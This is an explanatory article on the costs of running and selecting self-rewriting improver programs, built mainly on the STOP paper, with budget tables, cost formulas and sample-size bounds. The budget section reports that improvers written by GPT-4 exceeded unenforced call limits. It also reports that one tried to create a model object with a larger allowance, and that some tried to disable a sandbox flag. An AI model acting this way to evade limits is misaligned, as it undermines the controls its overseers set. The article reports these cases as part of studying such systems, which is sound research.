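# Resource limits in self-improving AI: what it costs to run an improver and what it costs to select one

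## What an improver is and which budgets it has

An improver is a program that takes a solution to a task and returns another solution, meant to score higher. Most improvers in current research give a language model the current solution, collect several rewritten versions, score them and keep the best. An improver is itself a program, often a few dozen lines of Python, so an improver can rewrite it too. Repeating that step is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, an idea that I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky both published in 1966. The repetition takes a lot of computation, mainly because nobody can tell from the code alone whether a rewritten improver is better, so someone has to run it on tasks and score the results.

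In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) defined the procedure precisely and tested it with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. STOP changes only the improver's code, not the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so Zelikman and colleagues do not count it as full recursive self-improvement.

Engineers now call the changeable part of such a system the harness. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on improving harnesses automatically, defines it as everything around the weights: the prompts, the control flow that determines when the system plans or stops, the tools, the memory files, and the rules for what input the model gets at each step. An improver like STOP's is a small harness that does one task. *Dalek* (2026), which surveys this line of work, classes STOP as a minimal form of recursive self-improvement and describes later systems that can edit more of themselves,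 up to and including the procedure that makes the edits.

### Tasks, utilities and improvers

A task in STOP is a pair $(u, s)$. The starting solution $s$ can be any string of text, and in the experiments it is the source code of a program. The utility $u$ is a function that gives every solution a score. The improver can call this function, and the prompt also includes a written description of it to give the model the scoring rule. This description is usually the function's source code with irrelevant details removed. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the code with a description in plain English, the model proposed non-trivial improvements less often.

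The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden subset of the ten bit positions. The solver receives 100 ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the hidden positions is odd or even, but about one label in twenty is wrong. It must predict the correct labels of 20 new strings. The solution $s$ is a Python program that makes these predictions, and its utility is its average accuracy over 20 independent instances. The description shown to the model also says that a program scores zero if it needs more than 100 milliseconds on an instance.

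An improver $I$ takes the utility, the current solution and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution:

$$s' = I(u, s, L), \quad \text{ideally with } u(s') \gg u(s).$$

Because the definition includes the word "ideally", it also covers programs that usually make solutions worse, including some of the improvers that STOP produced.

### The seed improver

STOP starts from the seed improver, a short program that the authors wrote by hand. The seed improver first composes a prompt that describes the model as an expert computer science researcher, includes the code of the current solution and the source code of the utility, and requests an improved solution that is "novel and non-trivial". The model must propose an idea first and then implement it.

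Next the seed improver sets the number of copies of the prompt to send. This is the number of samples the model may return in one call or the number of utility calls allowed, whichever is smaller, because any extra candidates could not be scored. The improver sends the copies as one batch at temperature 0.7, which adds enough randomness for the answers to differ. Then it extracts the code from each answer, calls the utility on each candidate, and returns the one with the highest score.

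The seed improver does not include the starting solution among its candidates, so it returns the best rewrite even if every rewrite is worse than the original. (An earlier draft of the program fell back on the original, but only when no rewrite scored above zero.) The authors deliberately kept the program simple because, during self-improvement, the prompt has to contain code that itself contains prompts, which quickly becomes confusing. A short prompt also uses fewer tokens. They tried several variants and kept the one that, by their informal judgement, drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4.

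### Meta-utility and rounds

To improve an improver in the same way, one needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average utility of the solutions that an improver produces on a set $D$ of downstream tasks, and call it the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L)).$$

For the parity experiments, $D$ held five identical copies of one task, because the model answers differently each time and a single run is weak evidence of an improver's quality. Each meta-utility call therefore requires five complete runs of the candidate.

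The meta-utility is itself a utility, and an improver's source code is itself a solution. That makes "improve this improver" one more task, and the current improver can work on it:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

One such pass is a round. In round one, the seed improver receives its own code as the solution, prompts the model for rewrites, scores each with the meta-utility and returns the winner, $I_1$. In round two, $I_1$ receives its own code and applies whatever method it now contains. The experimenter sets the number of rounds in advance, based on the available resources. While rewriting the improver, the model gets no information about the downstream task except that the score is an average over some tasks, which makes it harder to write an improver that fits only one task.

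The meta-utility measures how well an improver handles ordinary tasks, while the next round needs an improver that is good at rewriting improvers. The revised *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2024) offers an intuition for treating these as the same skill, but no proof. It also describes a more faithful score that takes more computation, for a variant of the improver that needs no starting solution. A biased coin decides each step: with probability $\lambda$ the program works on a downstream task and receives its score, and otherwise it rewrites itself and the coin is flipped again. Each score takes an expected $1/\lambda$ program runs. At $\lambda = 0.25$ that is four runs, whereas the ordinary meta-utility, which STOP uses, needs one per task.

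### The separate budgets

Several limits apply at once, and they cap different things. The figures in the table are one example, taken from the description of the meta-utility and the parity task that Zelikman and colleagues showed to GPT-4. They treated these figures as adjustable settings.

| Budget | What it caps | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long a solution may run when the utility tests it | The author of the utility | 100 milliseconds per parity instance |
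| Model calls | Requests to the model in one run of an improver | The author of the meta-utility | 6 |
| Samples per call | Answers the model returns to one request | The author of the meta-utility | 6 |
| Utility calls | Solutions an improver may score in one run | The experimenter, through the utility | Calls × samples + 1, here 37 |
| Meta-utility calls | Improvers that a round may score | The experimenter, through the meta-utility | 37 |

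The default of 37 follows from the two values of six above it. Six calls with six samples each yield at most 36 candidates, so an improver can score each one once and have one scoring call left.

People set all of these limits. The improver decides only how to use its allowance, such as whether to draw many samples at once or a few at a time, and whether to pursue one idea at length or try several briefly. At first the authors wrote the limits into the seed improver's prompt, but later improvers often lacked them because the model had dropped the instructions for "simplification". When the authors did not strictly enforce the limits, most of the early programs kept to them, but those that exceeded them scored better, so selection favoured them. The authors then moved the limits into the utility's description and into the model object that each improver receives, which counts its own use.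 At least one proposed improver still tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance. An improver under selection will tend to exceed its budget wherever doing so raises the score and nothing prevents it, so the budget has to be kept outside the code that the model may rewrite.

Counting calls is also a rough measure of cost. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, lists STOP's caps on model and utility calls under budget parity, which is whether the compared systems had equal budgets. But of two improvers with six calls each, one may send prompts ten times as long and run up a much larger bill. *RRSI* counts the tokens the model uses in each run, which is closer to what a user pays.

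### The formal model of limited resources

The definitions so far leave out time. In an appendix on bounded resources, Zelikman and colleagues add it with a simple model of computation, in which every program runs one step after another and a fixed bound, $b_{\text{run}}$, limits the number of steps any program may take. The language model reads a text of at most $c$ symbols, writes one of at most $c$ symbols, and always takes time $k$ to do so. A program can also call a few special functions:

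- A clock returns, in one step, the number of steps the program has used so far. An improver can therefore measure how long a model call or a utility call took, and stop before it runs out of time.
- A sandbox runs another program with a timeout. The improver can try out an untested candidate without letting an endless loop consume the whole run.
- A source of random bits lets programs make random choices.

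A program that times out, crashes or contains invalid code returns a failure symbol, which has a utility of zero. All other utilities lie between zero and one.

A limit on model calls follows at once. Each call takes time $k$ and the whole run may take at most $b_{\text{run}}$, so

$$\text{number of model calls} \leq \frac{b_{\text{run}}}{k}.$$

If an improver is limited to one million steps and the model takes 50,000 steps to answer, the improver can make at most 20 calls, and fewer in practice because scoring candidates uses steps from the same limit. More calls allow longer programs as well as more candidates. The seed improver always returns a single answer from the model, so its program cannot be longer than $c$, but an improver that makes several calls can join the answers into a longer program.

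During a round of self-improvement, the current improver calls the meta-utility, which runs candidate improvers, and their running time counts towards the current improver's own limit. Since the candidates have the same limit, $b_{\text{run}}$, the current improver could never finish testing a candidate that needed all of it for one downstream task. Either the candidates must finish well within the limit, or the limit must be higher during selection than in ordinary use.

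This model assumes that each call waits for the previous answer, but real systems can send several calls at once. STOP reports that batching prompts mattered a good deal for keeping running times manageable, because GPT-4 responded slowly. A batch of six takes far less time than six calls in a row, though the user still pays for six answers. Time and money are therefore separate limits, and STOP's implementation caps calls explicitly rather than relying on the bound $b_{\text{run}}/k$.

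### Three claims about resources

In a short paragraph headed "Resource bounds" in the first version of the STOP paper, Zelikman and colleagues make three claims about how the cost of selecting an improver relates to the cost of using it.

They treat selecting an improver as "pre-optimization", which is done once and in advance. They say one can devote "significantly more resources" to it than to any given downstream task, because the improver may be used on many such tasks. Elsewhere they compare it to pretraining a language model, which also takes a lot of resources and happens before anyone uses the model. The argument implicitly assumes that the improver will be used on enough later tasks, and that the gains measured on the tasks in $D$ will carry over to them.

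From this they conclude that it is "essential for $I$ to run much faster than the procedure for finding ...". A search that tests candidates by running them must take longer than any one of those runs, but not necessarily much longer. The meta-utility does not reward a fast improver, because it averages the solutions' scores and subtracts nothing for the time or model calls spent on them. If one improver uses one model call and another uses six for a slightly better result, selection favors the second. Only the budgets limit the time and calls the chosen improver can use, so whoever sets them also decides, in effect, how much its later runs may use.

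A user can apply an improver twice by feeding the first result back in, so that the final solution is $I(u, I(u, s, L), L)$. The meta-utility scores only a single application, but as the STOP paper notes, "an improver can also do this internally using whatever budget it has". A program that loops four times, each time rewriting its best solution so far, still counts as one application, and the meta-utility scores the result of all four passes. Under the limits in the table, and counting a batch as one call, the seed improver uses one of its six model calls. A successor can use the other five for further passes without any change to the task, the budget or STOP's scoring.

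## Why selecting an improver costs more than running it

An improver that uses all six of its model calls takes more compute to run and test than the seed improver, which uses one. Selecting an improver takes a multiple of the compute of one ordinary run, because each round of self-improvement tests many candidates on several tasks each. In STOP, that multiple depends almost entirely on how many candidates a round may score and how many tasks it scores each one on.

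### The cost of a round, step by step

Let $B_L$ be the number of model calls an improver may make in one run, $B_u$ the number of utility calls, and $B_{\hat{u}}$ the number of meta-utility calls in a round. As before, $D$ is the set of downstream tasks used as tests.

1. One run of an improver on one task takes at most $B_L$ model calls and $B_u$ utility calls. The count $B_u$ includes the final call that scores the solution the run returns.
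2. One meta-utility call runs a candidate on every task in $D$, so it takes at most $|D|(B_L + B_u)$ calls.
3. One round makes at most $B_{\hat{u}}$ meta-utility calls. The current improver also needs up to $B_L$ model calls of its own to write the candidates.
4. Every round has the same limits, so $T$ rounds cost at most $T$ times as much as one.

Together these steps give

$$C_{\text{select}} \leq T \left[ B_L + B_{\hat{u}} \, |D| \, (B_L + B_u) \right].$$

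Zelikman and colleagues give the resource use of a single round as $O((\text{budget}_u + \text{budget}_L) \times \text{budget}_{\hat{u}})$, so the number of rounds, $T$, does not appear. This notation describes how resource use grows and leaves out constant factors and smaller terms. It therefore omits the number of test tasks, $|D|$, which was always five in the parity experiments, and the small term for writing the candidates. Anyone planning a budget has to put $|D|$ and $T$ back, since five test tasks take five times the resources of one.

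The sum in the brackets also gives a model call and a utility call the same cost. On the parity task, a utility call runs a short program, and the model's answers account for most of the cost. If scoring a task requires a long simulation, the utility calls may cost more. If a model call costs $p_L$ and a utility call costs $p_u$, the bracket becomes $B_L p_L + B_u p_u$, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

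### A worked example

The STOP paper gives two versions of the meta-utility's description, with different limits. The main version has the limits shown in the previous section's table. The other comes from an experiment on how often the model's rewritten improvers tried to switch off a safety setting called a "sandbox" flag. The table below counts only samples, the simplest measure of model use.

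| | Sandbox version | Main version |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in one run (calls × samples per call) | 5 × 5 = 25 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| Test runs per candidate | 5 | 5 |
| Candidates a round may score | 25 | 37 |
| Test runs per round | 125 | 185 |
| Samples per round in those runs | 3,125 | 6,660 |

Under the sandbox limits, a round may take up to 3,125 samples to test its candidates and 25 more to write them, while one use of the finished improver takes at most 25. These figures are calculated from the limits. In the sandbox experiment, Zelikman and colleagues only searched the generated improvers for forbidden code and never ran them.

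For the parity experiments, the STOP paper reports actual use of "about 3 thousand GPT4 calls" per iteration (per round) in each run. This is close to the ceiling of 3,125, but the two numbers come from different parts of the paper and may not count the same thing. A call probably means one sample. If it meant a request that returns several samples, 3,000 calls would exceed both the 625 requests that the sandbox limits allow for testing and the 1,110 that the main limits allow. The paper does not give the limits behind the figure, and a first round should use far fewer samples than the ceiling. The seed improver sends a single batch, so under the sandbox limits it has five candidates to test, which takes at most 625 samples. Only a successor that uses its whole allowance can bring a round close to 3,125.

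Scoring also takes computing time. With STOP's default of one more utility call than samples, and a fresh allowance for each test run, the 125 runs can make up to 3,250 utility calls. Each call tries a solution on 20 parity instances, for a total of up to 65,000 executions of small programs. At the description's limit of 100 milliseconds per instance, running them one after another would take up to 1 hour and 48 minutes. The paper's experiment notes mention a two-second timeout instead. If that applied to each instance, the maximum would be 36 hours.

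Zelikman and colleagues list as a limitation of STOP that its cost "grows substantially faster" than the cost of the improver it produces. This is because an improver that may draw $s$ samples in a run can also propose $s$ candidates when it acts as the searcher. Each candidate may draw $s$ samples on each of the $|D|$ test tasks, so testing takes up to $|D|s^2$ samples. In the example, going from 25 to 50 samples doubles the running cost but quadruples the testing cost, from 3,125 to 12,500 samples. If the experimenter instead holds the number of candidates fixed, both costs grow in proportion to $s$ and their ratio stays at about $|D| \times B_{\hat{u}}$.

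The number of test tasks matters just as much when the tasks are realistic. Zelikman and colleagues avoided the usual coding benchmarks partly because a single problem, which a program either solves or fails, is a very noisy test of an improver, and testing every candidate on the whole benchmark would be especially expensive. With 500 problems instead of five parity tasks, the sandbox limits would allow 312,500 samples per round. Running fewer tests costs less but makes it easier to pick the wrong candidate, and the number needed for a reliable choice is a statistical question.

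### Two arguments for a fast improver

The claim that an improver must run much faster than the search that finds it combines two separate arguments.

One reason is arithmetic. If a search makes 125 test runs, the average run can use at most 1/125 of the search's total computation. Nobody has to aim for this limit or enforce it. The limit doesn't apply to elapsed time, because someone with enough machines could do all 125 runs at once and finish the search in little more than the time of the slowest run.

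The economic argument is about what a user should want. Selection happens once and use happens many times, so after $n$ uses the average cost per use is

$$\frac{C_{\text{select}}}{n} + c,$$

where $c$ is the running cost. With 3,150 samples for one round and 25 for each use, the two parts are equal after 126 uses. After 1,000 uses, running the improver has taken 25,000 samples, and selection accounts for only 11 percent of the total. An improver that did the same job with 20 samples would by then have saved 5,000, more than the whole round of selection cost. So a user who expects many uses has good reason to spend more on selection in order to get a cheaper improver.

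This argument works only if the improver is useful on the later tasks, and STOP offers some evidence that it can be. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from the parity experiments, produced after four rounds, and tested it unchanged on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, but the margins varied widely. The average score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on 3SAT, a puzzle of finding values that make a logical formula true, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

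At 3,000 calls per round, that improver took about 12,000 calls to produce. Selecting it probably took more, because it was chosen from five independent runs of STOP. If all five lasted four rounds, the total was about 60,000 calls. Using the improver once on each of the five new tasks takes at most 125 samples under the sandbox limits. The experiment shows that the improvement can carry over to new tasks, but the improver was used far too few times for selection to be a minor part of the total computation.

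### The break-even point

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEvolver*, give the simplest formula for when such an investment pays. AgentEvolver is a system in which an AI agent revises its own tools and instructions while it works on a task, and the question is whether a revised part saves enough later to repay its development. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the cost per use before and after the change, and $C_{\text{dev}}$ the extra cost of developing and evaluating it. After $n$ uses the net saving is

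$$n(c_0 - c_1) - C_{\text{dev}}.$$

A new improver saves samples overall once it has been used more than $C_{\text{dev}}/(c_0 - c_1)$ times, where $C_{\text{dev}}$ is the number of samples used to find it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the numbers of samples the old and new improvers need per use, with $c_1$ smaller than $c_0$. Suppose the old improver needs 40 samples to reach a given quality, the new one needs 25, and finding the new one took 3,150. Each use saves 15 samples, so the new improver breaks even after 210 uses. If finding it took four rounds of 3,150 samples each, it breaks even after 840.

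All the terms must be in the same unit, such as time or tokens, and the formula assumes that both versions produce comparable results under comparable conditions. Zhang and colleagues add that the accounts should include any maintenance, changes in the workload and cases where the new version does worse. The time or tokens spent on development must also include failed attempts, because counting only the final, faster tool would understate the total. In AgentEvolver, failed attempts count towards the budget of the task during which the agent made them.

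A measurement by Zhang and colleagues shows how the formula behaves. While building a video game, the agent rewrote a tool that measures the brightness of a rendered image. The median time fell from 1,346 to 941 milliseconds (30 percent) on one real image, and from 334 to 32 milliseconds (91 percent) on an artificial test image. The break-even point depends on the absolute saving per use, which was larger on the real image, at about 0.40 seconds against 0.30. If development had taken a hypothetical ten minutes, the tool would have needed about 1,480 uses on images like the real one, or 1,980 on images like the artificial one, to win that time back. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate a break-even point, because they could not determine from their records the full development cost or how often anyone will use the tool. They also timed each version only three times per image.

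The formula needs a small extension for STOP, which selects for better solutions and puts no price on the calls that produce them. Its improvers may well cost more per use than the seed improver, and in that case the formula shows a loss however often they run. To count the better solutions as a gain, someone has to put a value on them. If each is worth $v$ more than the old improver's solution, the net gain after $n$ uses is

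$$n\left[v - (c_1 - c_0)\right] - C_{\text{dev}}.$$

Suppose each use of a new improver produces a solution worth two dollars more than the old one's but costs 50 cents more to run, and selecting the improver cost 300 dollars. The gain is 1.50 dollars per use, so selection pays for itself after 200 uses. This result depends heavily on $v$, the added value of the better solution, which for many tasks is only a guess. If $v$ is 60 cents instead of two dollars, the gain falls to 10 cents per use and breaking even takes 3,000 uses.

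### When the improver need not be fast

Neither argument holds in all circumstances, so "essential", the word in the STOP paper, is too strong for the general case.

The arithmetic argument fails when someone judges candidates without running them. Zelikman and colleagues mention that a learned model that predicts a solution's score could replace a utility that takes too much computation to evaluate. Similarly, a model that predicted the quality of improvers from their code could quickly select one that is very slow to run. Experiments would have to show how reliable such predictions are.

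The argument also fails, less obviously, when the test runs are shorter than the later uses. Many of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote read their sample allowance from the model object and run until they use it up. A search can test such a program with 25 samples per run, and a user can then give it 5,000 samples for one important problem. That single use takes more samples than the whole search round, which took 3,150. The arithmetic limits only how many samples an improver uses during its tests, and we can't infer from it how well the improver will use a larger allowance than it had in those tests.

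The economic argument is weak when an improver is used only once. Selection takes 3,150 samples and the run takes 25, so making the improver twice as fast would save only about 12 of the 3,175 total. The more important question is whether selection was worthwhile at all, since the same 3,150 samples would have been enough for 126 full runs directly on the task. The proper test is to compare both approaches with equal budgets.

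A fast improver is essential under either of two conditions, both of which STOP assumes: the search runs its candidates under the same conditions as later use, or the improver is later used so many times that the compute adds up.

### One program in two roles

In STOP, unlike in ordinary search, the program that conducts the search is the same kind of program as the ones it tests. In the second round, the improver $I_1$ writes up to 25 variants of itself and runs each on five tasks, so a single run of $I_1$ contains up to 125 runs of similar programs.

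Suppose all of this happens on one machine, one step at a time, and the inner runs count towards the outer run's time limit, as they do in STOP's formal model. Then an inner run can take, on average, at most 1/125 of the outer run's time. For example, suppose the model takes 30 seconds to return a batch of five samples, and scoring solutions takes negligible time. An improver that sends five batches in a row needs 2.5 minutes for an ordinary task. As the searcher, it needs 2.5 minutes for its own proposals and 125 times as long to test them, or 5.25 hours in total, so the time limit during selection has to be 126 times what an ordinary task requires.

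An improver that keeps working until its time is nearly up makes good use of that time on an ordinary task. But as a candidate under test, it would use up the time its tester needs for all the other candidates. The sandbox function in the formal model can prevent this by stopping an inner run after a chosen number of steps. Selection then favors programs that do well in about a hundredth of the time, which may not be the best programs for the full limit.

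STOP's code avoids a similar shortage of model calls. The meta-utility creates a new model object with a full allowance for every test run, and does not count the inner calls against the allowance of the improver conducting the search. If it did, that improver's 25 samples would have to cover 125 test runs, or one sample for every five runs, and no improver could test its candidates properly. The fresh allowances make self-improvement workable, but they also mean that the 25-sample limit on one run does not indicate how many model calls the run triggers when the task is an improver.

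### Why rounds add up and levels multiply

The compute STOP uses grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, because every test ends in an ordinary task. When a candidate works on a parity problem, it calls the parity utility, which runs a short program and returns a number. Nothing in that test starts another search, so the second round takes about as much compute as the first, and ten rounds take at most ten times as much as one.

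The practical reason for scoring improvers on downstream tasks is that testing directly how well a candidate improves improvers would take many more samples. In a direct test, the candidate rewrites an improver, and the result is scored on ordinary tasks. To do the rewrite, the candidate runs its own search. Under the sandbox limits, it draws 25 samples and makes 25 meta-utility calls, each of which takes up to 125 samples. Scoring the result takes 125 more, so one test takes up to 3,275 samples instead of 125.

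Going one level deeper, one could test how well a candidate produces an improver that is itself good at improving improvers. If $K_j$ is the cost of one score with $j$ such levels above the ordinary tasks, then

$$K_{j+1} = 25 + (25 + 1)K_j, \qquad K_0 = 125.$$

The 25 inside the brackets is the number of scores the candidate requests during its search, and the 1 is for the final scoring of what it returns. A round that tests 25 candidates costs $25 + 25K_j$. The next table compares this with repeating ordinary rounds.

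| Rounds or levels | Samples for that many ordinary rounds | Samples for one round with that many levels of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,150 | 3,150 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 81,900 |
| 3 | 9,450 | 2,129,400 |

Each further round adds 3,150 samples, while each further level multiplies the number of samples by about 26. The right-hand column is a low estimate because it assumes each candidate is tested on only one improver-rewriting task. Five repetitions, as in STOP's ordinary tests, would raise the factor per level to about 130.

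STOP uses less compute, but it measures less directly how well a candidate improves other improvers. A candidate can score well on parity problems and still be bad at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason why an individual run of STOP may get worse from one round to the next.

### The recursive objective

The coin-flip score from the previous section is meant to cover both skills. It applies to a maximizer, a program $M$ that needs no starting solution. Let $\tilde{u}(M)$ be its average score on downstream tasks, and let $M'$ be the maximizer that $M$ returns when the utility it has to maximize is the coin-flip score itself, $u^{\lambda}$. The coin lands heads with probability $\lambda$, and then

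$$\text{heads: } u^{\lambda}(M) = \tilde{u}(M), \qquad \text{tails: } u^{\lambda}(M) = u^{\lambda}(M').$$

Zelikman and colleagues calculate an expected $1/\lambda$ runs, which is correct for a single chain in which $M$ produces a maximizer, that maximizer produces another, and so on until the coin lands heads. But the calculation leaves out the calls to $u^{\lambda}$ that $M$ makes within each step to choose among candidate maximizers. The first maximizer they suggest, for example, prompts the language model for several programs and uses $u^{\lambda}$ to select the one with the highest score. Each call to $u^{\lambda}$ flips the coin again and may start another search.

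The full cost follows from the definition, though the STOP paper does not state it. Assume that every maximizer makes $q$ calls to $u^{\lambda}$ when producing another maximizer, that all coin flips are independent, and that there is one downstream task and no time limit. Let $E$ be the expected number of maximizer runs in one evaluation of $u^{\lambda}$.

- On heads there is one run, on the downstream task.
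- On tails there is also one run, but it contains $q$ evaluations of $u^{\lambda}$, and one more evaluation scores the result. That makes $1 + (q + 1)E$.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

$$E = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\left[1 + (q + 1)E\right] = 1 + (1 - \lambda)(q + 1)E,$$

and therefore

$$E = \frac{1}{1 - (1 - \lambda)(q + 1)} \quad \text{if } (1 - \lambda)(q + 1) < 1.$$

If the condition fails, the expected cost is infinite. When $q = 0$, the expected cost is $1/\lambda$, so the paper's figure is exact for maximizers that never call their utility. More downstream tasks would raise the cost of heads but leave the condition unchanged.

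The product $(1 - \lambda)(q + 1)$ is the average number of new evaluations that one evaluation starts. The evaluations form a branching process, which eventually stops if this average is below one but may go on forever if it is above one.

The condition is hard to meet. It requires $\lambda > q/(q + 1)$, so the coin must land heads more than half the time if each maximizer makes a single call, and more than 96 percent of the time if each makes 25. At $\lambda = 0.25$, no maximizer that makes even one call has a finite expected cost. With 25 calls, about three evaluations in four would never end, because nearly every evaluation that starts with tails sets off an endless chain of further evaluations. Raising $\lambda$ can make the expected cost finite, but fewer evaluations then test whether the program can produce a good maximizer, which is their purpose. At $\lambda = 0.98$ and 25 calls,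 the expected cost is only about 2.1 runs, but just one evaluation in fifty tests this ability. The rest measure downstream performance, much as the ordinary meta-utility does.

In the formal model, the time limit would cut off such an evaluation and give it a score of zero. At $\lambda = 0.25$ and 25 calls, an evaluation that starts with tails would almost always be cut off unless each maximizer gave the evaluations inside its run a smaller share of its time. If the 26 evaluations at each level divide the time equally, one three levels down gets less than 1/17,000 of the original limit.

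## How many test runs a reliable choice needs

An improver's score varies from run to run because the language model answers the same prompt differently each time and the test tasks are only a sample. Picking the candidate with the highest score therefore partly selects for luck. Suppose a round tests 25 equally good candidates five times each, and single runs have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 25 averages will exceed the true score by 8.8 points on average. This overestimate, known as the winner's curse, can look like an improvement when there has been none. Running each candidate 20 times instead of five would only halve the overestimate.

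A standard deviation of ten points between single runs is plausible for STOP. Zelikman and colleagues report 57.7 ± 3.0 percent over ten runs for a baseline that makes a single attempt, and 64.2 ± 0.9 percent for one that keeps rewriting its best solution. If those margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's main chart, single runs had standard deviations of about 9.5 and 2.8 points.

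A fresh test of the chosen improver removes the luck from its reported score. Zelikman and colleagues scored their chosen improvers on 50 parity instances not used in the selection. But a fresh test at the end cannot correct a bad choice. In one search on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent turned out to be no better than the one the search started from. Choosing well requires more runs during selection, and statistical theory gives numbers of runs that are sufficient.

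### A guarantee for every possible program

Let $\hat{u}(I)$ be an improver's meta-utility on $n$ tasks drawn independently from some distribution, and $\bar{u}(I)$ its expected utility on a new task from the same distribution. All utilities lie between zero and one. Lemma 1 of the STOP paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every improver of at most $l$ symbols satisfies

$$|\hat{u}(I) - \bar{u}(I)| < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

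where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Whoever then picks the improver with the highest $\hat{u}$ gets one within $2\varepsilon$ of the best, since the tests may overrate the winner by up to $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by as much.

The proof starts with a single program. Its scores on the $n$ tasks are independent numbers between zero and one, and a concentration inequality limits how far their average is likely to stray from its expected value:

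$$\Pr\left[|\hat{u}(I) - \bar{u}(I)| \geq \varepsilon\right] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = 2\delta^2|\Sigma|^{-2l}.$$

The union bound extends this to all programs at once: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Fewer than $|\Sigma|^{l+1}$ programs have at most $l$ symbols, so the chance that the tests misjudge any of them by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

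$$|\Sigma|^{l+1} \cdot 2\delta^2|\Sigma|^{-2l} = 2\delta^2|\Sigma|^{1-l} \leq \delta$$

whenever $l$ and $|\Sigma|$ are at least two.

For a program of 2,000 characters over 100 symbols, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 921,000 tasks, and every candidate has to run on all of them. The program's length accounts for nearly all of that total. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent adds only about 390 tasks, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the total. With five tasks, the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 43$, which is useless for scores between zero and one.

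This many tasks are enough, but a real search may need far fewer, because the bound covers about $100^{2000}$ texts, most of which are not valid programs. Covering all of them makes the bound hold no matter how the search found its winner.

STOP's own test set gives no such assurance about new tasks because it consists of five identical copies of one parity task. Averaging over the copies only reduces the effect of the model's randomness on that task.

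### When the candidates are known in advance

If the experimenter has a list of $N$ candidates before scoring any of them, the union bound has to cover only those $N$. Each then needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For 25 candidates, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 346 runs each, or 8,650 in all. STOP used five each, or 125 for 25 candidates. At 25 samples per run, the larger number would take up to 216,250 samples instead of 3,125. And it only guarantees a winner within 0.2 of the best candidate. To get within 0.1, each candidate needs 1,382 runs.

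These figures assume that scores vary as much as possible, as they can when a program either solves a task or fails it. Parity scores vary less. If single-run scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, about ten runs per candidate give the same accuracy of 0.1. That may help explain how STOP made progress with five runs. Measuring all 25 candidates to within 0.02 would still take about 240 runs each.

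### Candidates written in the light of earlier scores

STOP's seed improver sends all its prompts in one batch, so every candidate exists before it scores any. A successor may instead score a few candidates, give the best one back to the model and have it write the next few from that one. From the second round on, the starting program was also chosen by an earlier selection. If every selection uses the same tasks, luck on those tasks has influenced which candidates exist, and the calculation for a fixed list of candidates no longer applies.

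Using fresh tasks in every round solves this, because candidates cannot have adapted to tasks that have never been used. This requires only modestly more tasks per candidate. Four rounds of 25 make 100 candidates, for which the formula gives 415 tasks per candidate instead of 346. Zelikman and colleagues describe a variant that draws a new random task for every score, so $n$ scores need only $n$ independent tasks.

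Reusing the tasks across rounds requires enough of them to cover every candidate that could have arisen. Suppose each round passes only its winner to the next. With the model's random choices held fixed, there are 25 possible second batches, 625 third batches and 15,625 fourth batches. Including the first batch, that makes 406,900 possible candidates. Covering them still takes only 831 tasks, because the required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the model also receives exact scores or individual failures, many more histories become possible.

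| What the guarantee has to cover | Tasks per candidate, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|
| 25 candidates listed in advance | 346 |
| Four rounds of 25, fresh tasks each round | 415 |
| Four rounds of 25, same tasks, only the winner passed on | 831 |
| Every edit of a fixed program that 50 characters can describe | about 11,700 |
| Every program of up to 2,000 characters | about 461,000 |

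The last row is half of Lemma 1's figure because the formula for a list of $N$ programs is tighter.

Program length is one measure of how much a search could have adapted to its tests. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use a more general one, called capacity. They study a learner that predicts labels from independent examples and can also modify itself. The capacity of a family of predictors is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that some number of examples suffices for every data distribution if and only if the family of all predictors the learner could reach through its own edits has a finite capacity $K$. The number is then of the order of

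$$\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. This has the same form as Lemma 1, with $K$ in place of $l\ln|\Sigma|$.

The condition always holds for programs of limited length, because a finite set of predictors has finite capacity. The theorem therefore does not reduce the number of tests STOP needs, but it matters for systems that keep adding tools, memory and code. Each addition can raise the number of tests needed for a guarantee, and if nothing limits the growth, no number of tests can provide one.

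Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for accepting edits. The new version must stay within a family with a preset capacity cap, and its error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error, and $\tau$ is a chosen margin. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. The same validation data can be used for many edits, provided nobody sets the cap or the thresholds after looking at it. But at $\varepsilon_V = 0.1$ the rule rejects any edit that lowers validation error by less than 20 percentage points, and most real improvements are probably smaller than that.

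### Choosing the fastest program

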